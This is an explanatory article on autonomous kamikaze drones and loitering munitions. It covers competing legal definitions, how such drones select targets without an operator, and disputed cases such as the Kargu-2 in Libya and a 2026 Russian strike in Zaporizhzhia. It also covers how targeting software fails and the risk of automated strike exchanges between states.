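# Autonomous kamikaze drones and the risk of automated strike exchanges between states

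## What autonomous kamikaze drones are and what an automated exchange would mean

A loitering munition, which newspapers tend to call a kamikaze drone, is an armed drone that can wait over an area, find a target and destroy it by crashing into it. With most models, an operator watches the drone's camera picture and picks the target. A few models can pick targets themselves. These belong to a wider class called autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (2021), military technology journalist Kelsey Atherton counted seven producers of loitering munitions: China, Israel, Iran, Russia, Taiwan, Turkey and the United States. Azerbaijan, Germany, India and South Korea had bought theirs.

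An automated exchange is a series of strikes and counterstrikes that nobody decides on individually. It could happen if two armed forces each connected their autonomous kamikaze drones to sensors and gave them standing instructions to retaliate. A strike by one side would then trigger a counterstrike by the other, which would trigger another in return.

### The weapon and its neighbours

A loitering munition waits over an area and searches for a target. Like a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone is expendable and explodes on impact, but it flies at a target, usually at preset coordinates, and spends little or no time over the area. The Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia fires at Ukraine, is the familiar example. The press calls both types kamikaze drones, which obscures the fact that a one-way attack drone, in its basic form, does not search for targets.

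Cruise missiles are faster and carry heavier warheads than loitering munitions, but they are less able to wait in the air for a target. A Block IV Tomahawk flies at about 880 km/h with a 450 kg warhead. The Israeli Harop, a loitering munition, flies at 190 km/h with a 23 kg warhead, but it can stay in the air for six hours. The categories overlap, since the Block IV Tomahawk can also circle for a while.

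A first-person-view (FPV) drone is often a commercial racing quadcopter with a grenade or rocket warhead attached. A pilot watches the video from its camera and steers it into the target. Without targeting software, the pilot makes every decision. But engineers can add such software to FPV drones, one-way attack drones and loitering munitions, so the type of airframe doesn't reliably show whether a person or software picks the target.

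### From radar hunters to cheap cameras

Autonomous kamikaze drones were first developed to counter surface-to-air missiles, which by Atherton's account brought down more than 200 US aircraft in Vietnam. These missiles depended on radar, which reveals its position whenever it transmits, so crews learned to move around and transmit only occasionally. This made the radars harder to hit with an ordinary homing missile, which has little time to wait for a signal. The American HARM, for example, detonates about four and a half minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles. The Israeli Harpy, in production since the late 1980s, can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles while it waits for a radar to switch on, and it can recognise the signal without an operator.

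Tanks, trucks and soldiers do not emit signals that identify them, as radars do. In 1998 the US military and Lockheed Martin began work on LOCAAS, a small jet-powered munition intended to recognise vehicles by comparing their three-dimensional shape with stored ones. The programme cost about $150 million and was cancelled. In the 2000s and 2010s armed forces mostly bought loitering munitions, such as the Harop, that carried a camera and were linked by radio to a human operator, which made them less autonomous in this respect than the older Harpy.

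Price and jamming have since pushed the other way. In November 2023 Ukrainian soldiers claimed to have destroyed a Russian Tor air-defence system, worth some $24 million, with a single donated FPV drone. The same money would have bought 14,000 such drones at about $1,700 each. By then both armies were making thousands a month. Jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation, gives armies a reason to let the drone finish the job alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites Ukrainian intelligence as saying that Russia introduced the V2U in February 2025. This loitering munition reportedly uses AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

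So machines have been selecting targets for at least three decades, but the kind of target is new. A Harpy that errs will probably hit some other radar, whereas a drone that uses a camera to find vehicles or people has to tell a soldier from a farmer. Atherton sees the legal and moral difficulty in making that distinction.

### Who selects and who engages

Target selection means choosing which object to attack, and engagement means carrying out the attack. Software can do much of the engagement without selecting the target. Terminal guidance, for instance, steers a drone in the last seconds of flight, often after a person has chosen the target.

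Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by where the human stands relative to this "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A human on the loop can only watch and stop the weapon. When the human is out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after launch. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) argues that the last two differ in degree rather than in kind, using the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry does not count the commander as on the loop, because the gun selects and engages targets by itself. It similarly argues that people may supervise the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoot at incoming missiles and rockets, but cannot keep up with them.

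Sources don't use the three phrases consistently. *Warfare* equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, while Just Security equates "in the loop" with it. Just Security's usage fits the official American categories better, because the Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if a person can do no more than override it.

One product can also fit more than one category of human control. The Altius drones of the American firm Anduril can recognise targets, track them and run a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which is in the loop. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends on what an armed force permits as well as on what the hardware can do. This makes drones very hard to classify from the outside, because photographs of wreckage don't show what the force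 had permitted.

### Two definitions and a disputed drone

The US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when it came out, was "a human operator", but the meaning is the same because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. None had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a Thousand Cuts"), a Russian summary of Washington Post reporting.

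The directive's other category, semi-autonomous weapons, covers those that engage only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a "specific target group". A drone sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, even if it chooses among the vehicles, but one sent to attack any tank of a particular model is autonomous, because a model does not count as a specific target group. Just Security raises the case of a swarm that sets off after a formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier and finds that the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

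The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that watches over the law of armed conflict, published a definition in 2021 that describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person launches it or switches it on, the weapon triggers its own strike when its sensor readings match a generalised description, called the "target profile". The person using it therefore may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, a point the Turkish outlet A News also makes.

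The two definitions share most of their wording and agree on the easy cases. The Harpy is autonomous under both because its operators send it to an area with a description of radar signals, and it attacks whatever matches. The definitions differ on mines, which the ICRC regards as a rudimentary autonomous weapon but the Pentagon directive does not cover. The ICRC's wording also has no equivalent to the American category of specific target groups.

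In March 2020, drones attacked a retreating convoy of Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya. A 2021 UN report raised the possibility that autonomous weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter, had taken part. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 had hunted people on its own. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Atherton thought it hard to say definitively whether a machine had made the decision. The table below shows how the labels change across three possible versions of events. Its ICRC column is inferred from the ICRC's wording and is not an ICRC ruling.

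| What the operator did | US directive | ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one truck, and software steered the final dive | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Chose that convoy, and the drone chose the truck | Semi-autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| Sent the drone to attack any truck it recognised | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Most of the dispute over the Kargu-2 is thus about facts, which a better definition would not settle. Only the middle row depends on definitions.

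Governments have moved gradually towards a common text. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, still found no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The working draft at that point, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came from a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September on a text that includes a definition. According to a UN transcript of that month's session, the chair understood that a system still falls under the definition if it determines for itself which objects to attack within a category or class of targets. That is close to the American distinction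 between a formation and a model of tank, and it would include the last row of the table.

### The links of an automated exchange

All these definitions start the clock at activation. They ask what a weapon does after somebody has switched it on or launched it, and an automated exchange depends at least as much on what happens before. It has five links:

1. **An event is sensed.** Machines already do this. Radars, cameras and microphones pick up a launch, an approaching object or an explosion.
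2. **Somebody attributes it to the enemy.** People usually do this today, at least where the answer is the name of a state. Machines do something cruder. Iron Dome judges an object by its speed and direction, and it can shoot down a rocket without knowing who fired it.
3. **The event is matched to a rule for replying.** People write the rules in advance and commanders normally apply them. Local defence is the exception. The Department of Defense allows supervised autonomous weapons to intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and ships, against equipment only, without the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. But an interception destroys the incoming weapon. It is not a strike back at the other side.
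4. **A reply is launched.** A person usually orders it. US targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters reviewed for NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes current practice as one in which "a human initiates actions". For the future it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".
5. **The other side senses the reply.** Machines do this too, and the same links then run in the opposite direction.

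Machines handle the first and last steps of the chain, with people handling the steps in between. For an exchange to be automated, both sides would have to hand those middle steps to machines. If one side requires a person to approve each reply, the exchange stops until that person acts. A supervisor who can only veto is a weaker safeguard, because the reply goes out unless the veto comes in time.

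An automated exchange does not require autonomous drones. Software that detected a strike and launched one-way attack drones at a list of coordinates would be enough, even though the drones would not choose their targets. A Harpy launched on a general's order is an autonomous weapon, but it is not part of an automated exchange. CSIS, a Washington research institute, wants the software that connects sensors to strikes to count as a weapon system in its own right. That software seems the right thing to examine when assessing the risk of automated exchanges, and definitions that cover only individual munitions leave it out.

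No known public report documents an exchange automated on both sides, in which two armed forces trade strikes with no person deciding on the replies. The record has gaps, since public information often fails to establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as A News notes. Still, the risk is largely a projection from things that exist separately, namely defences that fire at machine speed and wars in which both sides have used loitering munitions.

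People fear that such an exchange could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows in scale or intensity although neither side intended it. This differs from an "unintended engagement", the Pentagon directive's term for a weapon hitting the wrong target. Even if every drone on both sides hits only what its rules allow, the two governments may end up in a war neither chose if each reply is a little larger than the last. A drone may also strike a bus by mistake without causing escalation, if the other side accepts an apology.

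## How a drone finds and attacks a target without an operator

When nobody steers the drone, people have to make most of their decisions before launch. They choose an area, describe what the drone should look for and set a point at which it should give up. Software then follows a fairly standard sequence of steps. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake affects the later ones. For example, a drone that has misjudged its own position may search the wrong village, even if its search software works correctly.

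### One attack, step by step

Suppose a unit sends a loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles along a stretch of road behind the front. Before takeoff, the launch crew loads instructions onto the drone: the boundaries of the area, the target profile (the generalised description in the ICRC's definition), perhaps an order of preference among kinds of vehicle, and a time limit. The decision whether to launch is the commander's last that doesn't depend on a working radio link.

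The drone then has to establish where it is, normally by satellite navigation. If jamming blocks the signal, software can estimate the drone's position by matching the camera's view of the ground to stored pictures of the terrain. Irina Terekh, who runs the drone maker Fire Point, says in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a survey of experts by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, that her company uses this method for the last correction before a strike. Another expert in the article warns that a system error during a 200 km autonomous flight could leave the drone endangering friendly troops or civilians. An operator with a link can correct the course, but without that link, an error in the drone's position estimate can take it outside the boundary that people set at launch.

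Inside the area, the drone flies a search pattern while its camera feeds pictures to the software. A connected operator sees the same pictures and can move the search or call it off.

Detection marks the parts of each picture that might contain an object, and classification gives each part a label and a score, for example "military truck" with a score of 0.8. Many programs do both in one pass. People shape the result well before the flight by choosing the thousands of example images from which the software learns its categories and by setting the score below which it ignores an object. A connected operator can also overrule a label. The score measures only resemblance. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares the camera image with earlier examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. A truck full of shells and a truck full of evacuees may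 therefore get the same score, although the law of armed conflict treats them very differently.

If the software has labelled three vehicles, it ranks them by applying the preferences that people set before launch to their labels, scores and positions. This step is target selection in the strict sense, and a human in the loop would have to approve the top-ranked vehicle at this point.

During the final approach, the software locates the target in each new camera frame and uses its position to correct the drone's steering until the drone hits it. A connected operator can still break off the attack but has little time to do so. At its top speed of 72 km/h, the Turkish Kargu-2 covers 500 metres in 25 seconds.

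An operator can abort the attack, or the drone can abort it under conditions that people set in advance, such as losing sight of the target, leaving its assigned area or running out of time. Depending on the model, the drone then climbs away to search again, lands or destroys itself. Preset conditions are a poor substitute for an operator because they cover only situations that someone anticipated, while an operator can also react to unexpected ones, such as a school bus pulling up beside a targeted tank.

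### Three designs

Israel's Harpy combines the detection and classification steps by searching for a matching radar signal. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so this is probably the easiest target profile for software to apply. However, the signal doesn't show what is near the target, because a radar parked beside a clinic transmits the same signal as one in an empty field.

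The Harpy counts as autonomous under both the American and the ICRC definitions, but *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) notes that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded such weapons in an autonomous mode. Even this textbook example is therefore called autonomous because of what it can do, and there is little public evidence of how its owners use it.

With terminal guidance, the operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it, then the software takes over. After the lock, the drone no longer needs a connection to its operator, says Viktoria Kovalchuk, a spokeswoman for the Ukrainian government's military technology organisation Brave1, in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes in Salon how a Ukrainian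 FPV drone lost its link in November 2025 and went on to hit what was probably a Russian tank, which its operator had already picked. Some of Russia's Geran drones, which derive from the Shahed-136, now carry a seeker that works the same way.

One Ukrainian product described in that article handles the last 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the average distance for target recognition in combat at about 1 km, up from 300 metres, and at 2 km in the best conditions. As this distance grows, more time passes between the operator's last look at the target and the strike. At the Kargu-2's top speed, 2 km takes 100 seconds, long enough for a family to walk up to a parked vehicle after the operator last looked at it.

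In the third design, software does everything from search to impact, and people set only the area and the kinds of object to attack. It works much like the Harpy but uses a camera to find targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had used a drone in Russian-occupied Crimea that chose its own targets and had no radio connection to a pilot, though Ukraine had not mass-produced it.

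| | Radar homing | Terminal guidance | Image recognition within an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose | The area and the kinds of radar | The individual target | The area and the kinds of object |
| Software chooses | Which radar to hit | The path to the target | Which object to hit |
| Link to an operator | Not needed after launch | Needed until the operator locks on | Not needed after launch |

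### Why jamming favours software that picks the target

A remotely piloted drone relies on radio to send video to its operator and receive commands. Jamming either signal can ruin the attack. Ukrainian pilots have reportedly lost thousands of drones a month to Russian jamming, according to International Business Times.

Terminal guidance solves this only for the end of the flight, because the operator must see the target before the link fails. If jamming starts while the drone is still searching, the software has no chosen target to steer towards. The force must then either accept losing the drone or let the software search for and choose a target. One of UNN's experts describes the second option, in which the operator directs the drone to the area and, after contact is lost, the drone looks for the target itself.

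A drone that transmits no radio signals is also harder to detect. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, told UNN that Russia could use AI to make its strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence. Autonomy also reduces the number of pilots an army needs, which matters when it launches many drones at once.

The argument from jamming is weaker for targets that do not move. People can choose a refinery from a satellite image days in advance, so the drone only has to navigate to it. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, and an armed force could get most of that gain without letting software choose a target. Some drones in Ukraine also trail an optical fibre, which keeps the pilot connected despite radio jamming but limits the range. The jamming argument for the third design is strongest when the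 target is mobile, far away and unknown at launch. Supply trucks behind the front fit that description, as does much civilian traffic.

Choosing the third design for this reason has a drawback, because the link that jamming threatens also carries the order to abort. Bode and Watts describe the usual safeguards on loitering munitions as authorising the strike, monitoring the drone over a two-way data link and being able to call the attack off. Losing the link removes all three, leaving only the limits people programmed before launch.

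A drone could carry a radio receiver just for recall, but it would then need a rule for what to do when it receives no signal. If the drone aborts, an enemy can stop every attack by jamming, so an armed force that adopted autonomy because of jamming is unlikely to choose that rule. If it continues, however, jamming disables the recall. Ukraine's Security Service described something close to this second rule for Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases. It said that drones that lost their signal would switch to AI guidance along a planned route and set off their warheads on reaching and identifying a designated target. Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) likewise reports, citing CSIS, that the software could guide the drones to their targets if the operator's connection failed.

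In an automated exchange, a government might launch drones in reply to a false alarm and learn the truth a minute later. It could recall them only if they carried receivers.

### A test in Sweden

In a January 2026 test, a drone from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout, searched an area, detected several objects, worked out their positions and ranked them. It then flew to the top-ranked one, an armoured engineering vehicle, and dropped an explosive on it. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320 seconds. The programme develops loitering munitions, which crash into their targets, but the drone in this test did not do so.

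A person pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. The mission did not need communications, but the pilot could not have intervened without a link, so the testers presumably kept one available. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* also leaves room for an occasional link, since it advertises autonomy without reliance on "continuous radio links". In a separate demonstration for the Swedish air force, Scaleout cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory, and its recognition software kept running at full speed. Losing the link evidently does little harm to recognition, but it prevents anyone from intervening.

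The headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, is accurate up to a point, and its second half adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human. People had also set the mission's parameters, which according to Tom's Hardware were to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. The software then chose the object on the ground that best matched that description. This would still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because people had specified only a type of vehicle. "NATO-backed" may also overstate NATO's role. Scaleout's project received 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites from a NATO programme for start-ups, but no NATO procurement order has followed.

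Of the cases here, this one leaves the least doubt about which choices people made and which the drone made, because the developers set up the scene and published a video. However, a staged scene is weak evidence about war. A successful demonstration shows that the drone can run the whole sequence onboard, but not how often it would make mistakes on a road with civilian traffic such as buses.

### Russia's V2U

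The evidence that the V2U can choose its own targets comes from wreckage that Ukrainian specialists took apart. They found a small computer suited to running AI software and concluded that the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence interprets this as an attempt to rely less on satellite navigation.

McAuliffe reports in Salon that V2U drones recovered in late 2025 no longer contained the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control. A person might have been watching the earlier versions' flights and could perhaps have intervened. If the later versions had no link of any kind, nobody could have intervened, whatever the orders were.

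The missing radio equipment is much better evidence that no operator supervised the drone than that the drone selected its own target. It does not show what the software was looking for, or whether the software chose among several objects or flew to one that people had specified. The accounts also describe recovered aircraft, not particular attacks. The analysis comes from Ukraine, which has strong reason to study these drones closely and some reason to present them as alarming. Its conclusion that the V2U was built to choose targets seems likely to be right, but how often the drone has done so is unknown.

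Claims about other Russian drones call for more caution. Ukrainian major general Vladyslav Klochkov wrote of the MS001, "It doesn't carry coordinates, it thinks." International Business Times reports that the recovered drone had thermal imaging, navigation that resists false signals, and radio equipment for coordinating with other drones. These features fit the ordinary sequence of navigation, search and recognition, and none of them requires thinking. An antenna also does not prove that a person is connected to the drone, because the drone may be communicating only with other drones.

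### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August, which drew on what Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators found in the wreckage. Most other accounts are based on that article. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence in detail.

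The group of about six drones transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small commercial computers but had no antennas for communicating with an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted. Experts could therefore view the terrain images stored on it and examine the code, which they said showed the kinds of target the software was trained to recognise and attack.

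The missing antennas and the radio silence strongly suggest that no operator was steering at the end, but they do little to show that software selected a target. A one-way attack drone flying to preset coordinates can be just as silent, and a camera with a computer full of terrain images might be used only for navigation. The evidence for target selection is mainly the code, and the published accounts rely on Ukrainian experts for what it contained. Reporters saw the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones, but the remains of the one that killed three people do not appear in the New York Times article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computers, according to The Insider's Russian edition, but this does not establish what the software did.

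Accounts then diverge over how much the drone chose:

- OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) has the drone independently selecting the petrol station.
- Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.
- International Business Times opens with a system operating "entirely on its own", then says that operators had sent the drone towards the general vicinity of the station.
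- Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, but explains that an operator is believed to program it to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the software picks something like a propane tank.
- The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also says that operators had directed it to a specific station.
- McAuliffe in Salon calls this a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people chose the station and software chose the aim point.

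Apart from their headlines, the detailed accounts largely agree that people sent the drone to the station or its surroundings and that software chose what to hit when it got there. The OECD entry differs, but it is an AI-generated summary with no evidence of its own, so there is no good reason to prefer it. Semafor's phrase "without a human in the loop" is compatible with the other accounts if it means that nobody approved the final choice.

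On this reading, the strike resembles a case in which an operator picks a convoy and the drone picks the truck. Such a case may fall into different categories under the American directive and the ICRC's definition. If the operators specified only the neighbourhood and the software looked for any fuel tank in it, the strike would be autonomous under both. Whether the operators specified "a specific station" or only "the general vicinity" therefore matters more than the word "fully" in the headlines, and the public evidence does not quite settle which they did.

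The drone apparently never reached the propane tanks. According to The Insider's Russian edition, it failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. That claim is narrower and safer than calling it the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The people who planned the attack still bear much of the responsibility, because they chose a petrol station in a city, where civilians were in danger whichever object the software selected.

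### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN report on Libya is still the most common source for the claim that an autonomous drone had hunted people by 2020. The panel of experts that wrote it was appointed to monitor sanctions, including the arms embargo, and was mainly concerned with which weapons had entered the country. The report is useful on that question, and the panel judged that forces affiliated with the Tripoli government had probably received the Kargu-2.

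The panel's report is much vaguer about the attacks on Haftar's retreating forces. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had pursued the convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. Because of the "or", any particular strike could have come from an ordinary remotely piloted drone. The panel also used the phrase "remotely engaged", which describes an attack by a remote pilot at least as well as one by a drone acting alone.

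The passage does not describe a specific attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or explain how the panel knew what the weapons were programmed to do. In May 2021, newspapers nevertheless reported that a drone had hunted down a human target without orders.

Public evidence is mixed on whether the Kargu-2 attacks without an operator. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two loitering munitions then in service, including the Kargu-2. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises an autonomous mode, and its chief executive has said that the drone has facial recognition. But in STM's promotional videos, an operator selects the target and the drone carries out only the final dive by itself (terminal guidance). The company has never publicly demonstrated the Kargu-2 both choosing and attacking a target by itself. The drone's range of about 10 km is also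 short enough for a radio link to its operator to be practical, at least without jamming.

The panel's report therefore indicates that one side probably had a weapon advertised as capable of autonomy, and that the panel believed such weapons had taken part in the pursuit. It does not establish that software selected a human target. It is also unclear whether Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers autonomously near Bakhmut around 2024, as some reports claim. McAuliffe notes in Salon that, according to other reports, people had preprogrammed those drones, in which case the software may not have chosen anyone. Flight records or software from the drones could settle either case, but neither has been published.

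## How targeting software fails

A drone can fail by missing the object it selected, or by selecting the wrong object and hitting it. Armies and manufacturers publish a fair number of figures on hits and misses but almost none on wrong selections, even though wrong selections are what endanger a bus driver behind the front and might convince a government that it had been attacked deliberately.

### Where the errors come from

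Recognition software is trained on example pictures and does worse on scenes that differ from them. A model trained on intact tanks in summer may miss a tank in snow or one that has lost its turret. It may also give a high score to an object outside its categories, such as a combine harvester, because it can only assign the labels it has. CSIS found that such software performs well in controlled settings but loses precision in a real war. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, wrote in June 2025 that people still have to retrain the models for new or complex environments. Ukrainian firms mostly train small models on small sets of images, which lets them retrain quickly when the front changes, but each model's training probably covers fewer kinds of scene.

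Smoke, fog, snow and darkness remove information from the images that targeting software receives. Infrared cameras help at night, but bad weather degrades their images too. Adya Madhavan's *Loitering munitions* (2025) lists rubble and electronic warfare as other sources of error.

Both armies in Ukraine put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS describes decoys as confusing both software and human operators, yet in the same paper it credits software with spotting decoys that deceive the human eye. These claims may both be true at different times, since each side changes its decoys once the other has learned to recognise them. Unlike fog, an enemy who sets out to deceive looks for the cases in which the software fails, so an error rate that testers measured on ordinary scenes is a poor guide to scenes that an enemy has arranged.

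Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by adding up its own movements, but the errors accumulate. If the error grew by 1% of the distance flown (an illustrative figure), the drone would be 2 km off after 200 km. Matching the camera picture to stored images can correct this if the ground has recognisable features and hasn't changed much since the images were taken. Over fresh snow or a town flattened by shelling, the software may find no match or choose the wrong place.

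The hardest errors to fix are those in which the software labels the object correctly but the law forbids attacking it. The law of armed conflict protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian targeting module called ZIR sorts objects into categories that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. A surrendering soldier still looks like infantry. In 2026, President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered, as The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports. A person watching the video can accept a surrender, but software would need a category for it and training images of all the ways people surrender.

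Madhavan raises a similar problem with the commander's intent, the purpose behind an order. Suppose a commander sends drones against vehicles near a bridge to stop a crossing. If the enemy abandons the crossing, a lieutenant might see that the attack no longer has a purpose, but the software still has only a list of vehicle types to go by. Bode and Watts think that targeting by sensor becomes less predictable as the range and flight time of loitering munitions grow. This makes sense because a drone that flies farther and longer will encounter more situations that nobody foresaw.

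### One target among 200 objects

Even accurate software can be wrong most of the time when real targets are rare. The numbers that follow are illustrative. A drone searches an area with 200 objects, of which one is a real target and 199 are cars, tractors, sheds and the like. The software detects 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On average it produces:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true detections
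- 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false detections

The share of detections that are right is 0.95 / (0.95 + 1.99), or about 32%. Roughly two detections in three are wrong, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise software that classifies 99% of objects correctly. The result depends heavily on how crowded the area is:

| Objects in the area, one of them a real target | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
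|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 1.99 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 19.99 | 5% |

The same software could thus do well over an empty steppe and badly over a market town.

A loitering munition strikes only once, so it can't attack everything its software flags. If it comes across the 200 objects in random order and attacks the first one flagged, it hits the real target about 41% of the time and something else about 58% of the time. In just under 1% of cases, it finds nothing to attack.

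People can improve these odds before launch by raising the score an object needs to be flagged as a target. Suppose a stricter setting cut wrong flags to 0.1% and detections of real targets to 80%. About 80% of flags would then be right, but the drone would miss one real target in five. An army that is short of drones and under attack may not accept that many misses.

None of the trials and battlefield figures described below includes a rate of wrong flags, so they can't show whether the 1% is realistic. The Decoder, citing CSIS, does give a false-alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones by their sound. That could mean that 1.6% of Zvook's alarms are false, in which case its alarms are very reliable. It could also mean that Zvook raises an alarm at 1.6% of all other sounds, in which case false alarms could easily outnumber real ones, as in the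 example. An error rate quoted for a targeting drone is ambiguous in the same way unless the source specifies which of these it means.

### Five wrong strikes or 500

In a second hypothetical example, an armed force launches 500 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong object, independently of the others. On average, 5 drones will attack the wrong object. In about one in 5,000 launches of this size, 15 or more will.

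Now suppose that all 500 drones run the same software, and that the conditions of the day have a 1% chance of exposing a flaw in it. In 99 launches out of 100, nothing goes wrong. In the other one, all 500 drones attack the wrong objects. The average is still 5 wrong strikes per launch, but the worst case is 500. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Whether drones err independently or share a flaw matters politically as well as statistically. A force whose drones err independently has occasional accidents, which it can investigate and apologise for. With a shared flaw, it might have no accidents until 500 mistaken strikes happen in one day, and the other side would find it hard to believe that they were accidental.

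Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. Ukraine's looks diverse. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) quotes the defence ministry's count of more than 200 companies making AI drones, with 46 AI products on the state marketplace. But CSIS found that many of the drones get their autonomy from ready-made modules. One Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, makes such a module for about $50 to $100, and dozens of manufacturers install it. Developers also build on existing open-source vision software, so two modules with different brand names could share a blind spot. How much the modules have in common is not public.

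Engineers who find a flaw in shared software can repair every drone that uses it with one update, but a faulty update would spread just as quickly.

### Hit rates with and without software

CSIS published the most widely quoted figures in a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. It also put the success rate at 10–15% for most missions with small, cheap FPV drones and at 30–50% for those flown by highly skilled pilots. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30–50% range in 2024 for manually controlled drones in general.

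The benefit therefore depends on how often the pilot replaced by the software already hits the target. Going from 15% to 75% multiplies the hits by five, while going from 50% to 75% increases them by only half. These rates are estimates from people in the industry, some of whom sell the software, and CSIS does not describe anyone flying the same missions with and without it. A strike also doesn't have to be very precise to count as a success, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius".

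The American manufacturer Shield AI claims a similar rate. Its president told Aviation Week in June 2026 that munitions with its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts (*Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). But a Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press it was "still raw, unfinished tech".

Ukraine has since run a more systematic test, which its Ministry of Defence described in September 2026 in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Drones from seven manufacturers each had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

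Testing drones on the same scenario with a published pass mark gives better evidence than a sales brochure, but three attempts are very few. A drone that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time has a 78% chance. Six of the seven products passed, which suggests that the group hits more than half the time but doesn't show which products are good. The task tested whether a drone could catch a vehicle, and the ministry doesn't mention any civilian traffic that the software had to avoid hitting. The ministry says that a human still decides whether to strike.

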